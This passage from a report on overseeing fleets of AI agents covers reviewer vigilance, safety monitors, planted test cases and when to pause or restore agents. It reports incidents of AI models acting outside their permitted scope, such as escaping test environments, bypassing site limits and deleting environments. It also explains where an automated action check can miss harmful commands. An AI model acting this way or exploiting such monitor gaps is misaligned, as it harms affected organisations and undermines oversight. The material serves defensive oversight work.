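Emergency doctors show a similarly brief reaction, in the form of extra checking. Records of 7,370 doctors show that after one of their patients turned out to have a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), they tested more of their patients with shortness of breath for the condition over the next ten days. The testing rate rose by 1.4 percentage points from an average of 9.0%, with no statistically significant change after the ten days.

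These short reactions come closer to a swing, because behaviour changed and then went back while the underlying risk stayed the same. But they are far smaller than going from approving everything to rejecting everything. Even at their most cautious, the warfarin doctors prescribed the drug to about three-quarters as many patients as before.

Swings may be larger where an organisation keeps pushing people in one direction. Patient Safety Solutions describes hospitals that encouraged vaginal births for women who had previously had a caesarean. The rate would climb, fall sharply after an obstetrician saw or heard about a ruptured uterus in one of these patients, and later climb again. This is one practitioner's recollection, with no figures, but it is the closest example of a repeating cycle in the medical evidence. An engineering manager who keeps asking for faster approvals might create the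 same cycle.

### What organisations restricted after AI agent incidents

Organisations can restrict agents much more abruptly than a doctor changes habits, because one decision can cover every agent. The best-documented examples come from Anthropic, which published several accounts of its own incidents in 2026.

On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during three cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the test environment and left it connected to the internet by mistake. A few days later, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had acted outside its permitted scope in the institute's own tests.

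In response, Anthropic paused outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also paused the riskier practice tasks it trains models on for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of test had resumed with a program that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person, or with equivalent monitoring by the outside tester. Most of the training had also resumed, but some high-risk tasks remained paused until someone could review them by hand.

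These pauses were broad within cybersecurity testing but did not affect the models ordinary customers use. Work stopped and restarted within weeks, but this is a poor example of a swing. Anthropic lifted most of the pauses after adding controls that it kept, so the risk had presumably fallen by the time work resumed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) likewise reports that Anthropic and OpenAI slowed or paused some training and releases, but neither stopped.

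Anthropic also searched much more widely for past failures after finding a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found the first three by searching about 141,000 records of its models' work. In August it discovered that this search had missed some records, and it found the fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million records, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

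A search like that increases scrutiny of low-risk and high-risk work alike, as a swing toward rejecting everything would, but it is temporary and covers only past work. There was also good reason to widen the search, because the narrower one had just missed an incident.

The widest restriction came in October, after milder events. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to the headline of Europa Press'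 *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), access will stay off until the company can guarantee control of its agents.

That decision covered every internal evaluation, whether or not the model in it had done anything wrong. It might be an overreaction to minor events, or a reasonable response to a run of incidents that all depended on a connection to the real internet. An organisation that can't yet tell which evaluations are dangerous has some reason to disconnect all of them, especially if most can run offline.

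The British institute also changed its practice after the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately provided internet access, which was standard in its cybersecurity tests at the time. By late October, internet access was no longer standard in those tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

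Amazon's case is less clear. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that, after several outages of its shopping site, Amazon now required a senior engineer to approve all AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The report drew on an internal email that the Financial Times had obtained, and on a briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes. Tech Brew (2026) describes reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage of Amazon's cloud service the previous December by deleting and recreating part of its own environment, although Amazon blamed people for that failure.

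Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it did not require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. It also said that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved code written by AI. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon identified an engineer's action, not faulty AI-written code, as the root cause. If Amazon is right, the widely reported approval rule never existed or was narrower than the reports suggested, so it is weak evidence for any of the three patterns.

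| Organisation | What it restricted | How widely | Was it later relaxed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, March 2026 | AI-assisted code changes | All those by junior and mid-level engineers, according to press reports that Amazon disputes | Unclear |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Outside tests and, briefly, internal ones | Yes, by 31 August, with new controls |
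| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Training on practice tasks | The higher-risk tasks | Mostly, by 31 August |
| AI Security Institute, by October 2026 | Internet access | No longer standard in cybersecurity tests | Not by 23 October |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Live internet access | All internal evaluations | No reported restoration by early December |

Anthropic paused work in the summer, resumed it in August and imposed a wider restriction in October. Each change followed either a newly discovered problem or a new control. This differs from a swing, in which people relax although nothing has been fixed, but the two could look the same to an outsider who saw only the dates.

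Public cases are also likely to leave out that kind of relaxation, because a company has reason to announce that it has tightened its rules after an incident but is unlikely to announce that staff have stopped following them. The table therefore gives plenty of evidence about what organisations ordered but very little about how carefully anyone checked agents' work six weeks later.

### Why checking might swing, and why it might not

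The obstetricians and emergency doctors reacted only briefly, which is some evidence that overseers swing. A vivid failure dominates people's decisions while it is fresh, but the memory fades even if the danger remains. It fades faster when agents rarely fail, because after the deletion the engineers may check thousands of commands without finding another bad one.

Workload also limits how long overseers can keep rejecting commands. Suppose the engineers reject 30% of the fleet's 10,000 daily commands, and each rejection takes five minutes to sort out. That would take 250 hours of work a day, and the team has only 48 hours. The engineers would have to start approving more commands again or shut agents down.

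The argument for inertia is that most decisions continue by default. Someone has to propose lifting a ban, and that person may get the blame if another agent fails. A ban also prevents people from seeing the agents work well, so distrust can outlast its cause. The warfarin study suggests that even harm as serious as a stroke may not push people back towards approval when the harm follows a refusal.

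Inertia can also keep people approving. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people changed their beliefs about an AI assistant too little, and they may change their habits even less. An engineer who has clicked "approve" for six months might read carefully for a day after the deletion and then go back to clicking, which would appear in the data as no lasting change.

Both arguments could be right about different restrictions, depending on how much a refusal disrupts the work of the person who makes it. A doctor who doesn't prescribe warfarin has no backlog the next morning, and a company may be able to run many tests offline for months with little trouble. But engineers who rejected ordinary commands would notice the delays within an hour. If this explanation is right, bans on a particular kind of access should tend to last, while extra scrutiny of everyday commands should fade. The cases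 above fit that prediction, but they are too few and too different to test it.

### Managers restrict while reviewers approve

An organisation can also become stricter and laxer at the same time, because managers decide what agents may do while reviewers decide how closely to check the requests they receive. After the deletion, the managers might ban access to live databases while the engineers kept approving everything else without reading it.

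Something like this swing happened in Anthropic's checks on its training tasks. In April 2026, months before it disclosed the break-ins, the company froze changes to those tasks for about a month because too many were faulty. It flagged more than 10% of them and returned each one to training only after it had been fixed and recertified. But Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

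The company doesn't say how often this happened or whether it was before or after the freeze, so the strict rule and the lax reviews may not have happened at exactly the same time. The reviewers were also judging training tasks, not the actions of a working agent. Still, the case shows that a company's leaders can take strong measures while some of its reviewers let problems pass.

A new rule can make individual checks more superficial. If a manager responds to the deletion by requiring two engineers to approve every command, each engineer has twice as many commands to read, and the time for each one falls from 17 seconds to less than nine. Each engineer may then read less and assume that the other has looked properly. A rule like the one reported at Amazon could have this effect if it sent senior engineers more changes than they had time to read, though nobody has published figures showing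 whether it did.

This view fits the evidence better than the idea that overseers swing from one extreme to the other. Organisations have imposed wide restrictions within days or weeks of an incident. Yet in June 2026, nearly a year after Replit's agent deleted a live database, users of Anthropic's coding agent were still adding rules that let commands run unchecked. These were different people at different companies, so the evidence doesn't prove that a single team tightens some controls while loosening others.

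### Following the same overseers through an incident

Apparently nobody has published a study that follows the same overseers of AI agents before and after a real incident. Mittal et al. and Wu et al. used surveys, and Dissanayake et al. planted the faults in their experiment.

The warfarin study's design would work here. Companies already log which commands each engineer approved, rejected or edited. A researcher could compare the last few delete commands each engineer reviewed before an incident with similar ones from the following week, month and year. Documentation edits could serve as the control, as the unrelated heart drug did in the warfarin study. If the engineers also rejected more of those edits, their caution had spread beyond the risk. The researcher would also need the date of every fix and a second team that had no incident, since a new model or a busy month could change rejection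 rates in both teams.

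## What helps a reviewer keep checking steadily?

A design can make reviewers check more on average without making their checking steadier. Suppose the engineers normally catch 40% of harmful commands, catch 90% in the week after the deletion, and are back at 40% a month later. A better screen layout might raise those figures to 50%, 95% and 50%, but the rate would still jump after the deletion and then fall back. A steadier design might keep the rate near 60% throughout. Almost every experiment on reviewers measures the average, and the few that include a failure seldom follow people for long afterwards.

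Most of the evidence also comes from other fields, such as airport security and simulated control rooms. The exception is automated screening of routine actions, which many users of coding agents rely on every day.

### Fewer decisions for people

One way to protect reviewers' attention is to have them review only an agent's plan and a few risky actions, while an automated check screens the rest. Anthropic describes such a check in its coding agent, Claude Code, which sorts actions into three groups. Reading and searching files needs no approval, and neither do commands the user has allowed in advance. Edits to the project's own files also go ahead, because the user can inspect and undo them later. An AI model allows or blocks everything else. When a user turns the check on, Claude Code suspends advance permissions that are known to let an agent run any code, such as permission to run any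 Python program.

The model first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. In Anthropic's tests, this step alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The model then reconsiders only the flagged actions with more reasoning, which cut mistaken blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If all of the invented fleet's 10,000 daily commands went through both steps, the check would wrongly block about 40 a day, compared with about 850 for the first step alone. If ten of those commands were harmful, as in the earlier alarm example, it would also miss one or two a day.

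A blocked agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach, so most mistaken blocks never reach a person. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the task if no user is available. At a mistaken-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 checked actions to reach 20 mistaken blocks, unless the same task kept triggering mistaken blocks. A request that follows repeated blocks therefore deserves much more attention than an ordinary permission prompt.

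The main objection is that the return to manual approval depends on how many actions the check blocks, so an agent whose first harmful command gets through never triggers it. The deletion could easily have gotten through this way. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of earlier commands, which makes it harder for malicious text in a file to mislead the model but also gives it less context. If the user had asked the agent to clear out the test system, and the command appeared to do that, the check might have allowed it. An engineer who read the plan might have approved it too, because the plan would have named only the test system.

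Fewer interruptions also mean that people see less of the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now runs nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at the technology company Gusto still verifies each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure, and one at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, goes back to manual approval when the agent reviews colleagues' code. Anthropic published these interviews to promote the feature, so they show how satisfied customers use it but not whether those customers catch more harmful actions.

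An automated check should be steadier than a person after an incident, because its settings stay the same unless engineers change them in alarm. In the study with 1,053 testers, its success rate also stayed flat as sessions went on. But nobody has measured whether people review more steadily when the check leaves them fewer decisions.

### Planted test cases

Airports test screeners during real work. In threat image projection, software adds stored X-ray images of weapons or bombs to the images of passengers' bags. When a screener reports something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether the software added it. Screeners therefore see images of dangerous items more often and get feedback, and managers can measure their performance.

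Airport screeners' scores on planted images of prohibited items predict how well they find real ones. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system planted an image in 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through, and screeners caught 79% of the items in the 1,184 tests analysed. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. The study had no comparison group without planted images, so it doesn't show how much using them improves detection.

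A fair score for one person requires many plants. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the first half-year, 93 planted items per screener gave scores a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. It took 357 to reach 0.9, the level Buser and colleagues consider ideal when scores have consequences for a person.

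Suppose each of the six engineers reviews 100 commands a day, including three planted ones. If their scores behaved like the screeners', a rough comparison between engineers would take 31 working days and a highly reliable one would take 119. A change in the team's overall catch rate could be detected much sooner, because the team would review 90 planted commands in a five-day week. If the engineers normally catch 80%, chance would usually move the weekly rate by no more than about eight percentage points either way, so a drop to 60% would stand out.

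Planted cases could therefore show whether scrutiny rises after the deletion and later fades, which approval rates can't do. The team would also need to count the harmless commands it refuses, since engineers who rejected everything would catch every planted command. A planted command must never run, even if approved, and reviewing each one takes time from real work.

Reviewers might learn to recognise planted items. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 professional screeners searched 600 images with planted items and the same images without them. About one planted image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Poorly aligned items were easier to find, but the effect was small. Without those items, Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate,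 the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

Familiarity may be a bigger problem. Detection of planted items rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, but they could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognize the images. They also warn that screeners who see only planted threats may assume a bag is safe once they learn that the system planted nothing in it. An engineer could make the same mistake by assuming that every suspicious command is probably a test.

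In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change that gives attackers a hidden way in, and measure the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has already planted failures in records of agents' work to test automated checks at Anthropic and OpenAI. But Pistillo and colleagues report that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic's tester study showed each person a planted dangerous command only once, so it couldn't track how anyone's checking changed over time. They also expect such tests to overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

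### Warnings graded by likelihood

If a monitor raises the same alarm whether a problem is only possible or almost certain, people have to guess which it is. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alerts that showed how likely a signal was. People did a tracking task while watching a display of four numbers for the signal. The alerts helped them divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

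Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared graded alerts with a plain alarm. Their 44 students ran the simulated chemical plant from the earlier alarm experiments. They decided whether to repair each container but couldn't check the alerts. Each of the three systems raised 68 alerts for 100 containers, 30% of which were faulty.

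| System | Alert | Share that were real | Alerts raised | Alerts answered, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain alarm | Alarm | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Two grades | Alarm | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Warning | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Three grades | Alarm | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Stronger warning | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | Weaker warning | 18% | 34 | 1 |

The graded systems led to fewer needless repairs, but people did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers. The table suggests this is because people responded to the strongest alerts every time but ignored most of the weak ones, and many of the faulty containers triggered weak alerts. If people chose at random among alerts of the same grade, they would have responded to about 16 of the 29 real alerts under the plain alarm, 18 under two grades and 20 under three.

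An alarm with a single grade that sounds only on stronger evidence may work even better. A later test with 59 people included such an alarm. Of its alerts, 69% were real, and everyone who used it responded to every alert. The strict alarm itself missed more faults, but with people responding to it, fewer faults were missed overall than with either graded system or a more sensitive single-grade alarm. This supports the earlier calculation that a more sensitive monitor can leave the fleet less safe.

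Trustworthy alarms are much harder to produce when harm is rare. The engineers' original monitor raised 5,085 alarms in ten days, 90 of them real. Suppose it could put 60 of the real ones in a red group with 60 false ones. The team would get 12 red alarms a day and could probably read them all, but the other 30 harmful commands would be among 4,965 amber warnings, only 0.6% of them real. Grading would help the engineers decide what to read first, but they would still need a separate way to check some of the amber warnings. None of these experiments involved AI agents or tested whether a serious miss changed how people responded to each grade.

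### Practising with failures

Letting people see an automated aid fail is more effective than telling them it can. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes an experiment in which engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. All 23 students whose results counted had been told that the aid might fail. About half of them also saw it miss two of ten faults during training.

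The students then worked for 100 minutes. When the aid first missed a fault, 80% of those who had only heard about failures also overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had practised with them. At the second miss, the shares were 22% and 18%. The unpractised group had apparently learned from the first real failure what the others had learned in practice, so practice was useful mainly because it let people learn this before anything was at stake.

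What the students learned applied only to the kind of failure they had practised. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of them followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment, people who saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training then checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch more closely for faults it had missed. If the engineers practise only with deletions, they may become no better at catching a backwards login check. They would need to practise with several kinds of failure, such as a command aimed at the wrong database, a disabled test and a false report of success, each in a copy of the system where nothing real can break.

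An early failure can also improve checking for a while in ordinary use. In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey), 88 engineering students used the same kind of aid, and its first diagnosis was wrong for half of them. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 4.5% of the students who had seen the early failure followed it, compared with 20.4% of the others.

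Among students who worked for two hours, those with the early failure looked at 97.4% of the information needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. The difference lasted the whole session. Their trust fell sharply after the first failure, recovered slowly, and fell less after the second.

That smaller fall is some of the best available evidence for steadiness after a shock, but it concerns trust rather than checking. The experiment ended when each student had responded to the final failure, so nobody knows whether the students with earlier experience would have checked the next diagnosis more evenly than the rest.

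The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic. It concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's wrong advice or to overlook problems the aid misses. The experiments fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some students who had experienced failures still made mistakes. Practice also can't guarantee that people understand the information they check. Of the 11 students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment who followed the wrong final diagnosis, five had opened all the information needed to see that it was wrong.

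The closest evidence for coding agents comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, who found that people improved after seeing the results of their first three tasks. Ordinary practice may explain part of the improvement.

### Showing each agent's record

After the deletion, the engineers have to judge 39 agents they did not see fail. Each request could come with the agent's own record on that kind of job and a list of what it shares with the agent that failed, such as the model, the instructions or the password. People generalised less from one algorithm's failure when they learned that the algorithms had little in common, so this information might stop distrust from spreading too far. It might also stop an engineer from trusting a copy of the failed agent just because it has a different name.

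Nobody appears to have tested such a display with a fleet of agents. Chen, Luo and Sra ran the closest experiment, reported in *Engaging with AI* (2025). They asked 108 people 20 questions about planning meals with diabetes. One group of 18 saw a chart comparing the AI's performance over time with their own. This group became more engaged with the task, but the improvement in their accuracy could have been due to chance. The chart covered just one AI, so the experiment can't show whether separate records help people tell agents apart.

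A clean record can make an agent look safer than it is, because a rare fault may not appear in a few dozen jobs. The display should therefore show how many relevant jobs the agent has done as well as how many went wrong. The list of shared features can also mislead, because it includes only the connections somebody has recorded. If nobody had known that the test password also opened the live system, the list would have falsely reassured the engineers.

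### Editing an output and deciding first

People may be more willing to keep using an imperfect system if they have some control over its output. In a 2018 follow-up to their forecasting studies, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people chose an imperfect model's forecasts more often when they could adjust them, even slightly. For the engineers, that control could mean being able to change a command before it runs, rather than only accept or refuse it.

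That might make people less likely to avoid the system after the deletion, but people who are willing to use a system don't necessarily check it carefully. An engineer who corrects a file name may feel that she has checked the whole command, even though she never looked at which database it would open.

Another approach is to make people form their own judgement before they see the system's answer. An engineer might write down which database a clean-up job should touch before she opens the agent's command. This would make a mismatch easier to notice. It also takes time, so it could work for a few high-risk jobs a day but not for thousands of commands.

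Answering first doesn't stop people from changing a right answer to a wrong one. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, all participants answered each question alone before they saw the AI's suggestion. In 203 cases the person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, and people switched to a wrong answer in 94 of them (46%). When the person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, people corrected themselves in 42% of cases, so bad advice swayed them about as often as good advice. They might have done worse without answering first, but the experiment had no group that skipped that step.

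*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests letting people and AI systems edit each other's outputs, and adding friction, such as an extra click, at critical points. An extra click takes little effort, but users who approve nearly every permission prompt would probably learn to click twice by habit. It is harder to write down an expected answer without thinking. These ideas come mainly from research on AI systems that give advice and leave the final action to a person. They may work differently when an agent acts within seconds of approval.

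### Help that changes with the reviewer's trust

A reviewer who distrusts every agent needs different help from one who has stopped reading. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested help that changes with the user's trust. Doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, and other participants answered school science questions. In each of 30 rounds, people decided alone, saw a simulated AI's advice, decided again, learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

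Doctors' trust in the AI affected both kinds of mistake. When the AI was right and the doctors disagreed with it, those with low trust rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time, compared with 40% when their trust was higher. When the AI was wrong, doctors with high trust accepted its diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 8% when their trust was lower.

For some participants, the AI added reasons supporting its advice whenever their trust was below 5. This reduced mistaken rejections at those times by 13–31%, depending on the task. For others, it added reasons why it might be wrong whenever their trust was above 8, which reduced mistaken acceptances by 10–23%. Showing either kind of reason all the time generally worked less well, and constant supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate. A forced ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced mistaken acceptances among people answering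 science questions. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

Of the designs tested so far, this one comes closest to something that could dampen a swing, because it pushes low trust up and high trust down. But each group had only 20 or 30 people, and the most anyone lost on a question was a ten-cent bonus. The design also relied on people reporting their trust after every round. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from behaviour alone, the estimates were too inaccurate to show reliably when it was low or high.

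The engineers couldn't rate their trust for every command, but they would know when an incident had happened. For a few weeks after the deletion, the screen could show why a documentation edit is safe, for example because the agent has no database access. After several quiet months, it could point out what might be wrong with a delete command. Showing reasons to approve would be dangerous for any agent that might share the cause of the deletion, because the engineers would be right to distrust that agent.

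## Which agents should an organisation pause, and when should it restore them?

When an agent deletes a database, engineers have to decide within minutes what to stop, before they know much about the cause. They can settle most of those decisions beforehand by agreeing to contain the agent that failed, pause the agents that might share the cause, investigate, restore the paused agents in stages, and put an expiry date on every emergency restriction. Nobody appears to have tested such a plan on a fleet of AI agents, so the best guidance comes from statistics and from fleets of aircraft and driverless cars.

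### Containing the failed agent

An agent is contained when it can do no further harm, and pressing "stop" doesn't guarantee that. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes several ways a stop can fail. If the agent has handed work to other agents, they may keep running after it stops, so the command should reach every agent it started. A time limit on each agent would end any that the command missed. Withdrawing a permission may also fail to affect a running task if the system checks permissions only when a task begins, so the change has to interrupt work already under way.

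The engineers also need to know which copy failed. If all 30 copies act through one account, the logs will show that "the agent" deleted the database but not which copy did it, so the engineers would have to stop all 30. Giving each copy its own identity would let them stop only the one that failed. The engineers could test the whole procedure once a month on an agent doing harmless work, since stop commands had no effect when the Meta director's agent was deleting her emails.

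### What to pause while the cause is unknown

In the first hour, the engineers know only that an agent deleted live data. They could block all 40 agents from changing live data and let documentation and ordinary coding continue. The block should be on the database itself, because an agent banned from running delete commands could still delete data with a Python program.

The engineers can narrow the pause as they learn more. Suppose the logs show that the agent used the shared password, and that nine of the 30 copies and three of the ten agents on the other model hold it. The engineers suspect the password, but they also suspect that the copies don't check what a password opens. They have reason to restrict 33 agents, the 30 copies and the three others that hold the password. Once they have withdrawn the password, the three can return to normal work, but the copies stay off clean-up jobs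 until the engineers have tested them.

The engineers may be wrong about the cause. If the real problem is an ambiguous sentence in instructions that all 40 agents share, the seven unrestricted agents could delete the next database. This risk is a good reason to keep the block on live data for every agent until tests support the suspected cause. It is a weaker reason to stop all work, because the engineers can limit the damage without knowing the cause, as long as they know which actions could do serious harm.

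A full stop is safer when the engineers can't be confident that the remaining work is harmless, because an attacker's hidden instructions may have reached the agents or because the failed agent gave a false account of what it did.

As a rough guide, a pause is worthwhile if the chance of another failure during that time, multiplied by the damage it would do, is greater than the loss from pausing. Suppose another database deletion would lose the organisation 2,000 hours of work. If stopping the whole fleet for a day would lose 100 hours, it is worthwhile when the chance of another deletion that day is above 5%. If blocking changes to live data would prevent the same deletion and lose only five hours, it is worthwhile when the chance is above 0.25%. The engineers can't estimate such chances accurately on the day, but the second threshold is so low that they hardly need an accurate estimate.

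### Investigating and restoring in stages

An investigation may not identify a single culprit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three problems: the logs may be incomplete, they may be complete but make the decisive step hard to find, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. If one agent labelled the live system as a test system and another trusted the label, permanently pausing either one would not fix the problem. The engineers would have to change how agents pass on such labels.

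When they have a fix, they could restore the copies' clean-up work like this:

| Stage | What the copies may do | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Clean up dummy systems | A number of clean tests that the engineers chose in advance |
| Full checking | Propose commands for real systems, each of which an engineer reads | A set number of jobs in which no engineer had to correct a command |
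| Sampling | Run clean-up commands themselves while engineers read a random share | No end: this is normal operation |

Five copies could go through each stage before the other 25, so that fewer agents can repeat the failure if the fix doesn't work. Choosing the numbers before an incident also helps, because otherwise a manager who wants the agents back can decide that whatever has been tested so far is enough.

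Every emergency restriction should have a review date, perhaps two weeks away, when a named engineer lifts it, renews it with a reason or turns it into a permanent rule. Otherwise, a restriction can stay in place just because nobody proposes lifting it. The restriction shouldn't lapse automatically, because the fault may still be unfixed. To keep renewal from becoming a habit, the engineer should have to report what the team has learned since the last review. Permanent repairs, such as withdrawing the shared password, don't need a review date.

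### How many clean tasks are enough?

If each task fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n tasks in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often ask how high p could be before such a clean run had less than a 5% chance of happening. The answer comes from

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value is called a 95% upper bound. It uses no starting belief, unlike the earlier estimate of the fleet's failure rate.

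To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the engineers therefore need about 3,000 tasks without a failure, or about 4,750 if one task fails. They can pool results from copies that have the same failure rate, so 40 copies would need to complete only 75 tasks each, and the invented fleet's 30 copies would need 100 each. If 40 agents each have their own rate, each one needs 3,000 tasks, or 120,000 in total. The pooled tasks have to differ, because 30 copies doing the same easy job provide little evidence about how they would handle a hard one.

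Only clean-up jobs count towards the total, and 3,000 of them would take nearly three years at 20 a week. The engineers could run most of the tests on dummy systems. They could also accept a weaker bound for a safer stage, in which an engineer reads every command. Sixty clean tests put the failure rate below about 5%, which may be good enough for that stage. If the copies can do their clean-up jobs without access to live data, the engineers don't need to worry about how often a copy would delete it.

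### One unlucky event or a higher failure rate?

The number of failures will vary from day to day even if the fleet hasn't changed. Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to tell ordinary variation from a real change. Suppose engineers audit 50 random tasks a day and normally find failures in 2% of them. They expect one failure a day, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 1. By convention, the upper limit is three standard deviations above the average, so the engineers would check whether the fleet had changed if they found four or more failures in a day.

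Chance alone would take them over that limit on 1.8% of days, or about once every 11 working weeks. If the failure rate tripled to 6%, they would exceed the limit on 35% of days, with an 89% chance of doing so at least once in a five-day week. A limit of five failures would cause a false alarm only about once in 300 days, but would detect the tripled rate on only 18% of days.

A sequential test updates the evidence after every task instead of every day. It compares two possible failure rates, 2% and 6% in this case. The engineers start with a score of 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.06/0.02, or 3, and each clean task multiplies it by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96. If the score reaches 19, they conclude that the rate has risen. If the score falls to 1/19, they conclude that the rate hasn't. Whichever rate is true, they will be wrong at most about one time in 20.

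One failure triples the score, but about 26 clean tasks cancel it out. Three failures in a row would be enough to conclude that the rate had risen, and 71 clean tasks in a row would be enough to conclude that it had not. The engineers can check the score as often as they like, whereas repeating an ordinary significance test every day would sooner or later give an alarming result by chance. They should start counting after the deletion, because the deletion is the reason they are testing, and including it would bias the result towards a higher rate.

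Neither method works well for serious failures, which are too rare to count by the day. The engineers could instead track the number of tasks between them. If serious failures normally happen once in 10,000 tasks, a second one would occur within 500 tasks of the first by chance only about 5% of the time. The engineers could also count near misses, such as commands that opened the wrong database but changed nothing, to get more data before any harm is done.

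### Auditing when nothing seems wrong

Random audits are good at detecting common faults but slow to detect rare ones. If 2% of tasks fail, a daily audit of 50 random tasks has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of including at least one failure each day, and a chance above 99% over a five-day week. If one task in 1,000 fails, the chance is 5% a day and 63% over 20 working days.

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every failure. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment fixed 39% of silent defects. If the auditor recognised the same share, the chance of finding a failure on a given day would drop from 64% to 32%.

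The audit is most informative if its size stays the same whether or not an agent has recently failed, because the engineers can then compare the weeks before and after the deletion. They can add targeted checks as long as they count those separately. A random sample also includes work that no alarm flagged and agents that everyone trusts, so it can reveal failures that the engineers would otherwise have no reason to look for.

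Fifty audits a day, at five minutes each, would take each of the six engineers about 40 minutes. After several quiet months, somebody will suggest dropping the audits. After an incident, emergency checks may leave no time for them. To manage this overload, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slowing the agents, pausing low-priority ones or adding reviewers. It also suggests testing reviewers by giving them samples of finished work and asking them to reconstruct what happened and where somebody could have intervened.

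### Grounding every 737 MAX

A narrow response to the first Boeing 737 MAX crash failed to prevent a second. The first aircraft crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety directive in November, FlightGlobal reports, but let the fleet keep flying. About a month after the crash, the agency privately estimated that the fleet would have at least 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the flight-control system, according to Roll Call (2019). A second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346.

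FAA engineers noticed similarities between the two 737 Max crashes and urged an immediate grounding. The agency waited for more detailed flight data and grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, later than any other aviation authority. Flying's *FAA Overruled Engineers on Boeing 737 Max Grounding, DOT Watchdog Says* describes this as senior officials overruling their own engineers. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* covers the same government review but attributes the delay to the need to obtain and understand the data. In both accounts, the FAA kept a fleet with a suspected common flaw in the air while it tried to confirm the cause. The objection to a narrow pause is very strong when the next failure could kill a planeload of people.

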